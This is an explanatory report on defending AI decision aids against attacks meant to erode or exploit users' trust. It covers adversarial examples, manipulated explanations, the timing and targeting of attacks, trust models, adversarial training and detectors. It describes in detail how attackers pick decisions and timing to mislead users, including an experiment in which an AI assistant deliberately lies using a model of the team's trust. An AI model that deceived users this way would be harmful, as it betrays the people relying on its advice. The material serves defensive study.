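# Defending AI decision aids against attacks that erode their users' trust

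## How an attack on a decision aid harms its users' decisions

An AI decision aid recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. A hospital's aid might read a scan and suggest a diagnosis, which the doctor accepts or overrules. An investor's aid might recommend one investment over another and give reasons. People with a good aid often decide more accurately than they would alone, provided they follow it when they should.

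An attacker can spoil that arrangement by interfering with the aid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by what they violate. Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Availability attacks stop people from getting timely and reliable access to the system. Integrity attacks make the system perform badly and produce the outputs the attacker wants. An attacker can mount an integrity attack during training by poisoning the data, or after deployment by feeding the model an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, defines integrity attacks just as broadly, counting biased outputs as well as incorrect ones.

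For a decision aid, a useful and slightly narrower definition of an integrity attack is deliberate interference that makes the aid give wrong or misleading output while people are using it. The definition includes misleading output because aids built on language models also write explanations, and an attacker can tamper with an explanation without changing the answer it supports.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

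Trust is a user's belief that the aid is competent and reliable, and reliance is what the user does with its recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI assistance, also distinguishes the subjective belief from the observable behaviour. A user can rely on an aid without trusting it, as when a doctor follows an aid they think poorly of because the waiting room is full. Earlier experiments suggest that people under tight deadlines tend to go along with the AI.

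Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting how often the user's final decision matches the aid's recommendation. But that count includes cases where the user already had the same answer in mind and so did not rely on the aid. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore also asked participants for an answer before showing them the aid's, and measured how often they switched to the aid's answer when the two differed. This is a better measure of reliance, though it is based on fewer cases.

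Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so higher reliance is not always better. Overreliance is following wrong recommendations, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in current conditions. If an aid was right 95% of the time last month but is right only 60% of the time under attack this week, a user who trusts it as much as before now trusts it too much.

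Model calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated aid assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 diagnoses, about 40 of them should be correct. An engineer can check this without involving users. Calibrated trust is a separate matter that concerns the user, since a doctor can ignore accurate confidence figures or believe inaccurate ones.

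### Two aims an attacker can have

One aim of an attack is to make users abandon a sound aid. Lu and colleagues start from the common finding that people who see an AI fail often lose trust in it, even when its overall performance is high. An attacker can exploit this by causing a few failures. In their model, the attacker gains whenever the user rejects a recommendation, right or wrong, and incurs a penalty for each attack. In their experiment, people identified birds with an attacked aid, and the choice of tasks to attack affected how much they kept relying on it.

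Older security work would have classified this aim differently. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) defines an availability violation as an attack that causes so many errors that normal operation breaks down, and an integrity violation as one that gets a malicious item past the system as a legitimate one. An attack on trust can put an aid out of use with far fewer errors, because the users themselves stop using it.

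The other aim is to keep users' trust so that they accept wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) study an attacker who manipulates the explanation for the aid's wrong answer but not the answer itself. They describe how the attacker might alter the centrally configured prompt templates of a clinical aid, or intercept and rewrite the text that a financial assistant displays.

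In one experiment on whether explanations maintain users' trust, 205 participants each saw 40 questions, with an AI answer and a short explanation written by a language model for each. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale and said what they based it on. In roughly 65% of cases they relied on the explanation, and their average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

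So people who could check the answer noticed something, while those who judged by the explanation mostly did not. The headline result does not support a broader claim. Across all the ratings, participants rated right answers a little under 0.4 of a point higher than wrong ones. They rated their trust but made no final decision, so the study measured trust but not reliance. They were online workers and people from a US university, who may be easier or harder to persuade than a radiologist.

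An attacker who wants people to stop using the aid needs it to make mistakes they will notice, while one who wants them to obey it needs a limited number of mistakes that pass for good advice. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe a self-limiting loop in the second kind of attack. Errors erode trust, so users stop following the aid, and the attack can no longer affect their decisions. The paper proposes that the attacker get around this by limiting the errors and letting trust recover between them.

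### One hundred decisions

Losing trust in the aid can protect users or harm them, depending on how well they decide without it.

If an aid alone gets 95 of 100 decisions right and its user alone gets 70, an attacker who spoils 5 of the aid's right answers lowers its score to 90. A user who still follows the aid every time gets those 90 right, while one who abandons it gets 70. The wrong answers alone reduce the number of correct decisions by 5, and abandoning the aid reduces it by 20 more.

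Those 20 can all fall on decisions that the attacker never touched. Suppose all 5 spoiled answers come within the first 20 decisions, after which the attack ends and the user, who no longer trusts the aid, works alone. The aid also makes 1 ordinary mistake in those first 20, so the user, still following it, gets 14 right. On the remaining 80 decisions, with no attack under way, the user alone is right 56 times. The aid would have been right 76 times, which is 20 more.

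Abandonment is not always a mistake, however. As the attacker spoils more answers, following the aid gets worse and working alone stays where it was:

| Right answers spoiled | Right if the user always follows | Right if the user works alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 |
| 25 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 55 | 70 |

If the attacker spoils 25 answers, the user gets as many decisions right by always following the aid as by working alone. If the attacker spoils more, the user should abandon the aid, and an attacker who keeps the user's trust does more harm than one who loses it. With 40 answers spoiled, a user who keeps following the aid gets 15 fewer decisions right than one who works alone. In general, if the aid alone gets *a* decisions right, the user alone gets *u* right and the attacker spoils *k* answers, always following the aid is better than working alone as long as *k* is smaller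 than *a* − *u*.

To apply this, a defender needs to estimate both accuracies, and studies differ on which is usually higher. In Fan and colleagues' (2025) simulation, the human was right 90% of the time and the aid 80%, so the margin *a* − *u* is negative. Users would do better without the aid even when there is no attack, and an attacker who drives them away from it improves their decisions. Fan and colleagues defend these figures as a cautious assumption, say that it does not hold everywhere, and vary both accuracies in further runs. For an aid that people adopted because it outperforms them, the 95-and-70 case is the better guide.

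The experiment on explanations is an extreme case in the table. Its aid was right on 10 of 40 four-option questions, about as many as random guessing would get, so participants would have lost almost nothing by ignoring it. Yet Fan and colleagues (2026) report that average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start of the session to 4.5 near the end.

The example simplifies in two ways that matter later. It treats every decision as equally important, although five wrong drug doses can do more harm than fifty wrong film recommendations. It also gives the user only two policies. A user who relied on the aid appropriately, by identifying the 5 spoiled answers and rejecting only those, would get 93 or 94 right on average, more than in either column of the table.

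### Why a defence against one aim can serve the other

Many of the obvious defences raise or lower users' trust regardless of whether the aid's answers are good. A message assuring users that the aid is sound will keep them from leaving it, but will also keep them following it when its answers have gone bad. Warnings lower trust even when the answers are good, and Fan and colleagues (2025) caution that overly defensive interfaces could make users needlessly sceptical and eliminate the benefit of having an aid.

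This can happen quickly, as the example of the 100 decisions shows. Suppose a warning system catches all 5 spoiled answers but also flags 15 others, and the user decides all 20 flagged cases alone, getting 14 right. The aid would also have got about 14 right, because it was wrong on the 5 spoiled answers but right on nearly all of the other 15. The warning system therefore caught every attack without improving the user's decisions, and a few more false alarms would have made them worse. An attacker who wants users to abandon the aid might not bother to spoil answers if setting off the alarm is easier.

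Two kinds of measures avoid the trade-off, at least in principle. Some keep wrong answers from reaching the user. Others help the user tell wrong answers from right ones, so that the user trusts the wrong answers less without losing trust in the right ones.

### The defender's tasks and the evidence for them

The defender's work roughly follows the course of an attack. The defender first works out which decisions an attacker would target, then hardens the model and adds checks that detect altered inputs. An aid built on a language model also needs checks on the sources it reads and the explanations it writes. Some attacks will still get through, so the defender must be able to alert users to a suspected one. Users also need help judging each recommendation on its merits, and they need to see how uncertain the model is. Showing uncertainty helps only if the estimates stay reliable under attack.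 After an attack, the defender works to restore users' reliance on the aid, but only as far as the aid again deserves it. Finally, the defender tests the whole defence with people.

Some of these tasks are much better understood than others, and it is easy to mistake one kind of evidence for another. Direct evidence about whether a defence works comes from people using an attacked aid with the defence in place, and it is scarce. The two human experiments described above showed people wrong answers that the researchers had planted, but neither included a defence, so they provide evidence only about the harm.

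Experiments with ordinary AI errors are far more common than experiments with attacks. In these, people work with an aid that makes its own mistakes, and researchers vary a design feature, such as a warning or a display of the aid's confidence, to see how people respond. The results apply imperfectly to attacks, because ordinary errors occur where the model is weak, while an attacker can cause an error on a case where the user feels sure of the answer, or wait until the user has stopped checking.

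Tests without users can measure how many altered inputs a detector catches or how accurate a hardened model remains, and some of these tests simulate the user. A good result means that fewer wrong answers will reach people, but it does not show how people will respond to the wrong answers that still reach them.

Almost all research on adversarial examples consists of tests without users. Fan and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, listed by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, for words such as "human", "trust" and "usability". That left 5,719 papers. They then scored how closely each abstract resembled a written description of six human-related topics, selected papers using a threshold score, and checked the results by hand. They found nine papers that dealt meaningfully with human factors, about one in a thousand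 of those on the original list.

The exact number is uncertain. The filter could miss a paper whose abstract barely mentions its user study. The list covers only arXiv preprints, and the count must stop early in 2025, because it includes just 646 papers for that year, against 2,717 for 2024. The list itself grew until September 2025, when it stopped updating at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a successor. But human factors would make up a tenth of the field only if the filter had undercounted such papers by a factor of a hundred. Of the nine papers, four concerned trust in AI systems, three ethical and social implications, and two whether people perceive the altered inputs. Fan and colleagues placed none under the heading of impact on decision-making.

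## Working out which decisions an attacker would target

Altering inputs takes work and risks discovery, so an attacker can rarely spoil every answer an aid gives. A defender who can predict which decisions the attacker will target knows which to protect first. The choice of target depends on the attacker's aim. Users notice errors most easily when they already feel sure of the answer, so those cases suit an attacker who wants them to stop using the aid. If the attacker wants users to accept a wrong answer, it is better to target a case where they have little basis for disagreeing.

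### An experiment on where the errors fall

The bird experiment by Lu and colleagues is the most direct test of whether errors on confident cases reduce reliance on an aid more than other errors do. Participants sorted pictures of birds into nine kinds, such as sparrows and gulls, with advice from an image model that was right on 96% of test pictures.

To estimate how sure people feel about each picture, the researchers ran a pilot study in which 179 people each sorted 20 pictures without an aid. They used the share of people who gave the most common answer as a proxy for confidence. If 18 of 20 people call a picture a gull, for example, it scores 0.9. The researchers then trained a second image model to predict whether a picture's score would fall in the upper or lower half, and it was right 87% of the time. An attacker could therefore build such a predictor with a separate group of people,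 before encountering any of the aid's actual users.

The main experiment had 225 participants, all online workers in the US, who each judged 26 pictures. For each picture they gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer, and then gave a final one. The first phase had 16 pictures, half easy and half hard by the pilot's measure. The researchers attacked 5 of the 16 by adding noise that made the model name the wrong bird. They picked the 5 either at random or as the ones on which people were most likely to be confident, according to the predictor. The wrong answer was either a random species or the species furthest from the picture by the model's own measure. Combining the two choices gave four groups.

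The second phase measured the after-effects. Everyone saw the same 10 pictures, with no attacks, and the aid was right on all of them. The researchers chose pictures on which 33% to 67% of pilot participants had agreed, because they expected reliance to vary most when people were moderately sure.

Participants whose confident cases were attacked followed the aid less often in the second phase than those who saw random attacks (p = 0.031, η² = 0.021). They also reported lower trust on a final questionnaire, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07, η² = 0.015). The groups did not differ significantly in how often participants switched to the aid's answer from a different first answer. The kind of wrong answer made no clear difference either. Lu and colleagues suspect that species the model treats as very different may look alike to people, so this result is only weak evidence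 that absurd errors do no more damage than plausible ones.

The effect on reliance is small. The timing of the attacks accounted for about 2% of the variation between participants (η² = 0.021), which is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations if the groups were about equal in size. The effect is also statistically fragile. It would not be significant under a strict correction for testing three outcomes, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The switching measure, which better isolates the aid's influence, did not confirm the effect.

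On the other hand, the design probably understates the difference between easy and hard cases. Half of the first-phase pictures were easy, so a random choice of 5 would include two or three of them. The experiment therefore compared attacks on easy cases with attacks on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Comparing them with attacks on hard cases alone might have shown a larger gap.

Every group was attacked, so the experiment measures the effect of timing but not how much an attack reduces reliance compared with no attack. The aid gave participants wrong answers on at least 5 of 16 pictures, or 31%, so those who noticed had good reason to trust it less. But acting on that distrust hurt their accuracy in the second phase. At most 67% of pilot participants had agreed on any answer to the pictures in that phase, so people working alone could expect to get at most 67% right. Even an aid that was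 right only 69% of the time, roughly its accuracy in the first phase, would have been a slightly better guide.

Users have good reason to mind errors on easy cases more, since a human adviser who mistakes an obvious gull for a sparrow will probably do worse on a difficult warbler. But an attacker can make a model fail on easy cases while it remains excellent on hard ones, so users who judge the model by its errors on easy cases will underestimate it on hard ones.

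When people have no other way to judge an aid, they also judge it by how often it agrees with them where they feel confident. Lu and Yin (2021) found this in three experiments without attacks, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. The effect changed once participants received information about the model's overall performance. A defender should therefore expect attacks on cases where users feel confident to do the most damage when users seldom learn whether the aid was right. In the bird experiment, for example, participants had only their own judgement of each picture to go by.

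Lu and colleagues advise defenders to make the model especially robust on cases where people are confident, or to plant decoys among those cases to catch attackers. This is sensible against an attacker who wants users to stop using the model, but protecting only those cases would leave the others vulnerable to an attacker who wants users to accept wrong answers.

### Modelling trust with hidden states

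To learn which errors would drive users away, a defender can fit a model of trust to records of how people use the aid. One option is a hidden Markov model, which represents trust as a small number of states that nobody observes directly. The user's state at each decision affects how likely they are to accept the aid's recommendation, and it may change from one decision to the next.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) presents such a model in three parts. The first gives the probability that a new user starts in each state, based on the person's background and the first task. The second gives the probability of moving between states, based on the current task and on whether the user was right to accept or reject the previous recommendation. The third gives the probability of accepting a recommendation in each state.

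Li and colleagues fitted the model to the decisions of 245 people who judged whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. The aid was right on 15 of 20 profiles, and its five mistakes were ordinary AI errors. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. The model predicted their choices better than several alternatives, including one in which users weigh the costs and benefits of following the aid. The researchers tried between two and six states, and three fitted best by their criterion. They also found that trust was more stable when wrong decisions carried a larger penalty.

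The version that Lu and colleagues adapted for attacks has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are four kinds of task, depending on whether people tend to be confident on the task and whether the attacker altered it. With three states, the model would need 24 transition probabilities, 12 acceptance probabilities and 2 starting probabilities, or 38 in all. A defender with a few dozen recorded decisions could not estimate them reliably.

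Researchers fit the model using expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess at all the probabilities. From that guess, it calculates how likely each person was to be in each state at each decision, based on which recommendations the person accepted and rejected. It then re-estimates the probabilities as if those likelihoods were observed counts, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The procedure does not name the states, so a researcher labels one of them "high trust" because people in it accept more recommendations. The states therefore describe patterns of reliance more directly than they describe beliefs.

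A defender can use the fitted model to update an estimate of one user's state. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of being in a high-trust state and a 20% chance of being in a low-trust state, and the aid then makes a glaring error. If 60% of high-trust users stay in that state after such an error and 10% of low-trust users move up to it, the chance of high trust falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. The user's rejection of the wrong answer adds little information, because most users in either state would do the same. If 70% of high-trust users and 90% of low-trust users reject it, the estimate falls only to 44%. Rejecting a right answer is more informative. If 10% of high-trust users and 50% of low-trust users do that, a rejection lowers the estimate from 50% to 17%.

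One of the model's inputs is whether a task was attacked. The researchers knew this, but a defender watching live decisions usually does not. The defender can fit the attack version of the model during an exercise in which colleagues plant the errors. In ordinary operation, the defender can use the version by Li and colleagues, which takes feedback on past decisions instead of the attack input. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a peaceful use of such a model, in which estimating whether a human supervisor is in a high-trust or a low-trust state helps a robot decide when to ask that supervisor for assistance.

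### Modelling trust by counting successes and failures

The other model is simpler and works with trust ratings. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, describe trust after each task by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). Each success of the machine adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α. Each failure adds w_f to β. If both numbers start at 1, then after n_s successes and n_f failures

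trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f).

Suppose a user gives each failure three times the weight of a success, so that w_s = 1 and w_f = 3. After 11 right answers, the distribution is Beta(12, 1), with a mean of 12/13, or 0.92. After 5 wrong answers are added, it is Beta(12, 16), with a mean of 12/28, or 0.43. The first phase of the bird experiment used the same numbers, with 11 clean pictures and 5 attacked ones. A user who weighed successes and failures equally would end with a mean of 0.67, close to the 69% of answers that were right.

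In this example, the first failure lowers trust more than any later one. After 11 right answers, one wrong answer lowers the mean from 0.92 to 0.75, while a twelfth right answer would have raised it by less than 0.01. After 100 right answers, one wrong answer would lower it only from 0.99 to 0.96. On this model, new users are the easiest to drive away, so a defender should watch the first weeks after an aid arrives or a new colleague starts using it.

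If the aid's reliability *r* stays constant, mean trust eventually settles at *r*·w_s / (*r*·w_s + (1 − *r*)·w_f). With the same weights, mean trust in an aid that is right 95% of the time settles at 0.86. So a user who weights failures more heavily than successes can keep undervaluing a good aid even after seeing many of its answers.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The drones' threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and no attacker caused its errors. To predict one participant's trust, Guo and Yang first estimated typical weights from the other 38, then adjusted them to the participant's own early ratings and occasional later ones. The predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also found three types of user, which they call Bayesian decision makers,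 oscillators and disbelievers, so a single pair of weights will not suit everyone.

The basic Beta model cannot reproduce the main finding of the bird experiment. It counts failures the same way on every task, so it predicts the same trust for a group attacked on easy pictures and a group attacked at random. One remedy is to count only the failures that users notice. As an invented example, suppose users notice all 5 wrong answers on easy pictures, but only 2 of 5 on a mixture, and take the other 3 as right. With the weights above, mean trust is 0.43 after the easy-picture attacks and 0.68 after the random ones, so differences in how many errors users notice could explain the effect. Given enough ratings, a defender can also estimate a separate failure weight for each type of decision.

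The choice of model depends mostly on the records available. A defender who has logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, but no questionnaires, can fit the hidden Markov model. The Beta model requires users to rate their trust from time to time but has far fewer parameters to estimate, so it suits a small group of users.

### Attackers who use a trust model

The same models can help an attacker. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 teams of three students, who each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided points between themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they believed. The team then learned the correct answer and scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

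In the first 10 rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. It lied by backing the player with the best record when that player was wrong. Twelve teams faced an attacker that used a version of the Beta model, and 13 faced one that used a small neural network trained on earlier games.

Scores fell under both attacks in Musaffar and colleagues' 2025 preprint, significantly with the neural network (p < 0.01) but not with the Beta model (p = 0.12). The neural network also lowered scores significantly more than the Beta model did (p < 0.05). The abstract describes both attacks as effective, a stronger claim than the Beta result supports. However, with only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

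No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so the comparison is between earlier and later rounds of the same games. Tiredness or harder questions could also have lowered the scores. A breakdown of 375 rounds makes this less likely. Teams chose about the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions before and during the attack, and average accuracy rose from 55% to 68% on easy questions and barely changed on the others.

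The teams did become suspicious under the neural-network attack and gave steadily fewer points to the answer the assistant recommended, but by then the attack had already harmed them. They did not learn to give more weight to their best player, perhaps because the assistant's deliberately wrong answers kept matching that player's. The setting also favoured the users because they learned the right answer after every round, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

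The players also gave the assistant less weight on easy questions and more on hard ones. This fits the division between the two kinds of target, since an error by the assistant is more likely to affect the final decision if the question is hard, and more likely to reduce users' trust in it if the question is easy.

### Timing in a simulation

Attacks can also vary in their timing within a series of decisions. Fan and colleagues (2025) studied this by simulating a user who made 10 decisions with an aid, using no human data. They measured harm by the number of wrong final decisions. The attacker did the most harm by attacking twice, with the attacks spaced out. More frequent or closely spaced attacks set off the self-limiting loop, in which the user stops following the aid.

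The simulation assumes that all decisions matter equally, that attacks cannot mislead the user's own judgement, and that the attacker knows exactly how the user's reliance changes. Working alone, the user is right 90% of the time and the aid 80%, and their errors are independent. There is no backup procedure for answers that look wrong. The user starts with a reliance score of 0.8 and follows the aid whenever the score is at least 0.7. After each task, the new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the user's rating of the aid's latest performance.

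The results depend heavily on these numbers. To compare good and bad timings, Fan and colleagues fixed the rating at 0.3 for an attacked task and 0.7 for a clean one. If nothing else affects reliance, one attack at the start lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70, which is exactly the threshold, so the user keeps following the aid. A second attack straight afterwards lowers it to 0.62. Clean tasks then raise it towards 0.70 without ever reaching it, so the user never returns to the aid. With a threshold of 0.71, a single attack would end reliance permanently, and spacing out two attacks would gain the attacker nothing. The researchers vary the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and report that users who rely on the aid more readily suffer more harm. But nobody has measured real users' thresholds in this model, so the advantage of exactly two attacks is not a reliable basis for planning.

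The assumption about accuracy matters even more, because it decides whether losing the user helps or hurts the attacker. Suppose a user accepts two wrong answers in a row at the start of 10 decisions and makes the other eight alone. Compare this with a user who accepts two widely spaced wrong answers and follows the aid throughout. The expected numbers of wrong decisions are:

| Accuracy without attack | Two attacks in a row, then user works alone | Two spaced attacks, user keeps following |
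|---|---|---|
| User 90%, aid 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| User 70%, aid 95% | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Spaced attacks do more harm at the accuracies used in the simulation. But if the aid is much more accurate than its user, driving the user away does more harm, so the attacker should prefer errors in quick succession.

A defender judging the danger should consider when wrong answers occur as well as how many there are. A few errors after a long run of good advice can do serious harm, and so can a cluster of errors early on. An alarm that responds only to a high average error rate could miss both.

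### Ranking decisions by confidence, stakes and exposure

A defender can use this to rank the types of decision the aid makes, such as "fracture on an X-ray" or "loan to a new business". This requires three estimates for each type: how confident users are without the aid, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how easily an attacker could alter the aid's answer. The procedure below combines ideas from separate studies, none of which tested the whole procedure.

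A user's confidence affects whether they will catch a wrong answer. The easiest way to estimate it, used in the bird experiment, is to ask a sample of the aid's real users to decide past cases without help and record how often they agree. Agreement is an imperfect guide because a whole department can share a mistaken belief, so it helps to ask people how sure they are and to compare their answers with the known outcomes. For individual users, *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a more detailed method. It fits a decision tree, a set of branching if-then rules, to a person's past choices, lets the person correct the rules, and uses the result to estimate how likely that person is to be right on a new case.

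A more direct test is to plant wrong answers in an exercise and count how many the users reject. The share rejected estimates *q*, the chance that a user catches a wrong answer of a given type. The exercise should use past or invented cases so that nobody acts on the planted errors, and participants should agree to it beforehand. People who expect errors will look harder for them, so the exercise will probably overestimate *q*.

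To account for stakes, the defender needs to know the loss *L* from one wrong final decision. Specialists can estimate this from past mistakes, considering whether someone later in the process would catch the error and whether its effects are reversible. The unit can be money or a simple scale, but it must be the same for every decision type. High stakes do not guarantee that users will check the aid more carefully. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people became more willing to use AI when errors were serious, and other research in which they became more cautious. The defender should therefore measure *q* at realistic stakes instead of guessing how stakes will affect it.

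Exposure is the chance *x* that an attacker who tries can change the aid's answer on a case of that type. To estimate it, the defender lists everything the aid reads, notes who can alter each item, and has a testing team attack the aid through those routes. A scan that never leaves the hospital network is less exposed than a photograph a patient uploads. The estimate should also reflect what an attacker could learn about the users. An attacker who can read the log of accepted and rejected recommendations can fit a trust model to it, so the defender should protect the log too. Fan and colleagues suggest making it harder to predict when users will rely on the aid, for example by adding cross-checks at random times.

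The two aims of an attacker then give two scores for each type of decision:

- harm from accepted errors = *x* × (1 − *q*) × *L*
- harm from lost reliance = *x* × *q* × *F*

Here *F* is the harm from later decisions that go wrong because a user noticed an error and relied less on the aid. Suppose that noticing one error makes a user stop following the aid on 5 of the next 100 decisions. If the aid is right 95% of the time and the user alone is right 70% of the time, those 5 decisions produce 1.25 extra mistakes. With an average harm of 4 per mistake, *F* is 5. The trust models can help estimate the fall in reliance, and a defender with enough data can give each type its own *F*. If users do as well without the aid, *F* is zero and only the first score matters.

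The figures below are invented for a hospital's imaging aid:

| Type of decision | *x* | *q* | *L* | Harm from accepted errors | Harm from lost reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fracture | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Faint lung nodule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Skin photograph sent in by a patient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.80 | 2.28 |

The obvious fracture would rank low if only wrong diagnoses counted, because doctors would catch nearly every error. It matters because catching those errors would make doctors trust the aid less. Doctors would miss more of the errors on the lung nodule, so these would cause more wrong diagnoses but less loss of trust. The skin photograph ranks first overall, mainly because it is so exposed to attack.

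The scores are per attempted attack. If the hospital reads a thousand skin photographs for every lung scan, an attacker has many more chances with the photographs, so the defender can multiply the scores by the number of attempts expected for each type. The two scores are also worth keeping separate because they call for different protection. A doctor will probably catch a false answer about an obvious fracture, so the priority is to stop it from appearing. For the nodule, a better way for the doctor to check the answer would also help.

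Most of these estimates will be rough, so the defender should halve and double each one to see whether the order changes. Here, halving *F* from 5 to 2.5 moves the nodule into first place, with a total of 1.70 against 1.38 for the skin photograph. The fracture stays last in both cases. A defender with these figures would protect both the nodule and the skin photograph first, and would try to find out how much a noticed error reduces reliance before putting much effort into choosing between them.

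## Hardening the model and detecting altered inputs

Once defenders know which decisions to protect, the next task is to stop altered inputs from producing wrong answers. They can harden the model so that small alterations no longer change its answer, or add a detector that rejects altered inputs before the user sees a recommendation. Both approaches suit aids that classify images, signals or records, such as X-rays, heart traces or tables of test results.

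Nearly all the evidence comes from tests without users, mostly on public collections of photographs.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on altered inputs labelled with the right answers. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the right ones. In adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it, the program reduces the loss under the most damaging alteration an attacker could make to each input:

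minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the loss. The attacker can only make alterations up to a fixed size. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a widely used recipe. One round of training goes as follows:

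1. The program takes a batch of training images and adds a small random alteration to each.
2. It calculates whether making each pixel value slightly higher or lower would increase the loss, and moves every value by 2/255 in the harmful direction. If a value passes the limit, the program moves it back to the limit.
3. It repeats the second step until it has taken ten steps.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered images, then starts again with a new batch.

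The program has to make new alterations in every round because the old ones stop fooling the model as it improves. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a round takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. They also include the loss on the unaltered images in training, to limit the drop in accuracy on such images.

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly when an attacker alters them within the limit. Developers' own tests tend to overstate it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that two researchers re-tested more than 50 hardened models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found that the robust accuracy claimed for most of them was more than 10 percentage points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now applies AutoAttack to every model it lists.

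In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 hardened models on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on three of its tests, next to the best ordinary model.

| Test images and limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Ordinary accuracy of the best unhardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
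| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are the best scores in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so newer models may have scored higher without being submitted. Even at the 75.28% scored on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of vehicles and animals, an attacker could cause errors on about a fifth of the pictures the model would otherwise classify correctly.

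Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design between the hardened and unhardened models. Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, hardened models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

Whether hardening is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an unhardened model gets every attacked image wrong. If hardening lowers ordinary accuracy by *c* points and gives a robust accuracy of *r*, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes only when the share of attacked images is above *c* / (*c* + *r*). For the CIFAR-10 models in the table, this threshold is 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7%. For ImageNet it is about 16%. If an attacker alters only 10 images in 10,000, the hardened CIFAR-10 model makes about 640 mistakes and the unhardened one about 60.

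This count weights all mistakes equally, but an attacker will try to cause the harmful ones. The additional ordinary mistakes also reduce trust. With the weights from the Beta model example, in which a failure counts three times as much as a success, mean trust settles at 0.99 for an aid that is right 99.5% of the time and at 0.83 for one that is right 93.6% of the time. Hardening a model could therefore reduce users' trust more, through ordinary mistakes, than an attack would have.

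More computing power will probably not remove the problem soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 74% accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10. They predict from the trend across many smaller models that this accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with present methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In a small test, they found that people also labeled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the remaining tenth so much that the original labels no longer fitted, so some of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one comes from a flaw in the test.

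They also cite an earlier finding that people are more easily fooled by altered images made to fool a hardened model. Hardening may therefore leave fewer wrong answers but make the remaining ones harder for users to catch. That would help against an attacker who wants users to abandon the aid, but it would help less against one who wants them to accept wrong answers. Nobody seems to have measured this with people using a hardened aid.

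These scores apply only to attacks within the tested limit. A model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail on a sticker placed over part of the image.

### Four kinds of detector

A detector leaves the model unchanged but lets the aid reject inputs that appear altered instead of answering. If the aid rejects a scan, the doctor reads it without help. Unlike hardening, detection need not make the model's answers on unaltered inputs worse, but each false alarm withholds an answer that was probably right.

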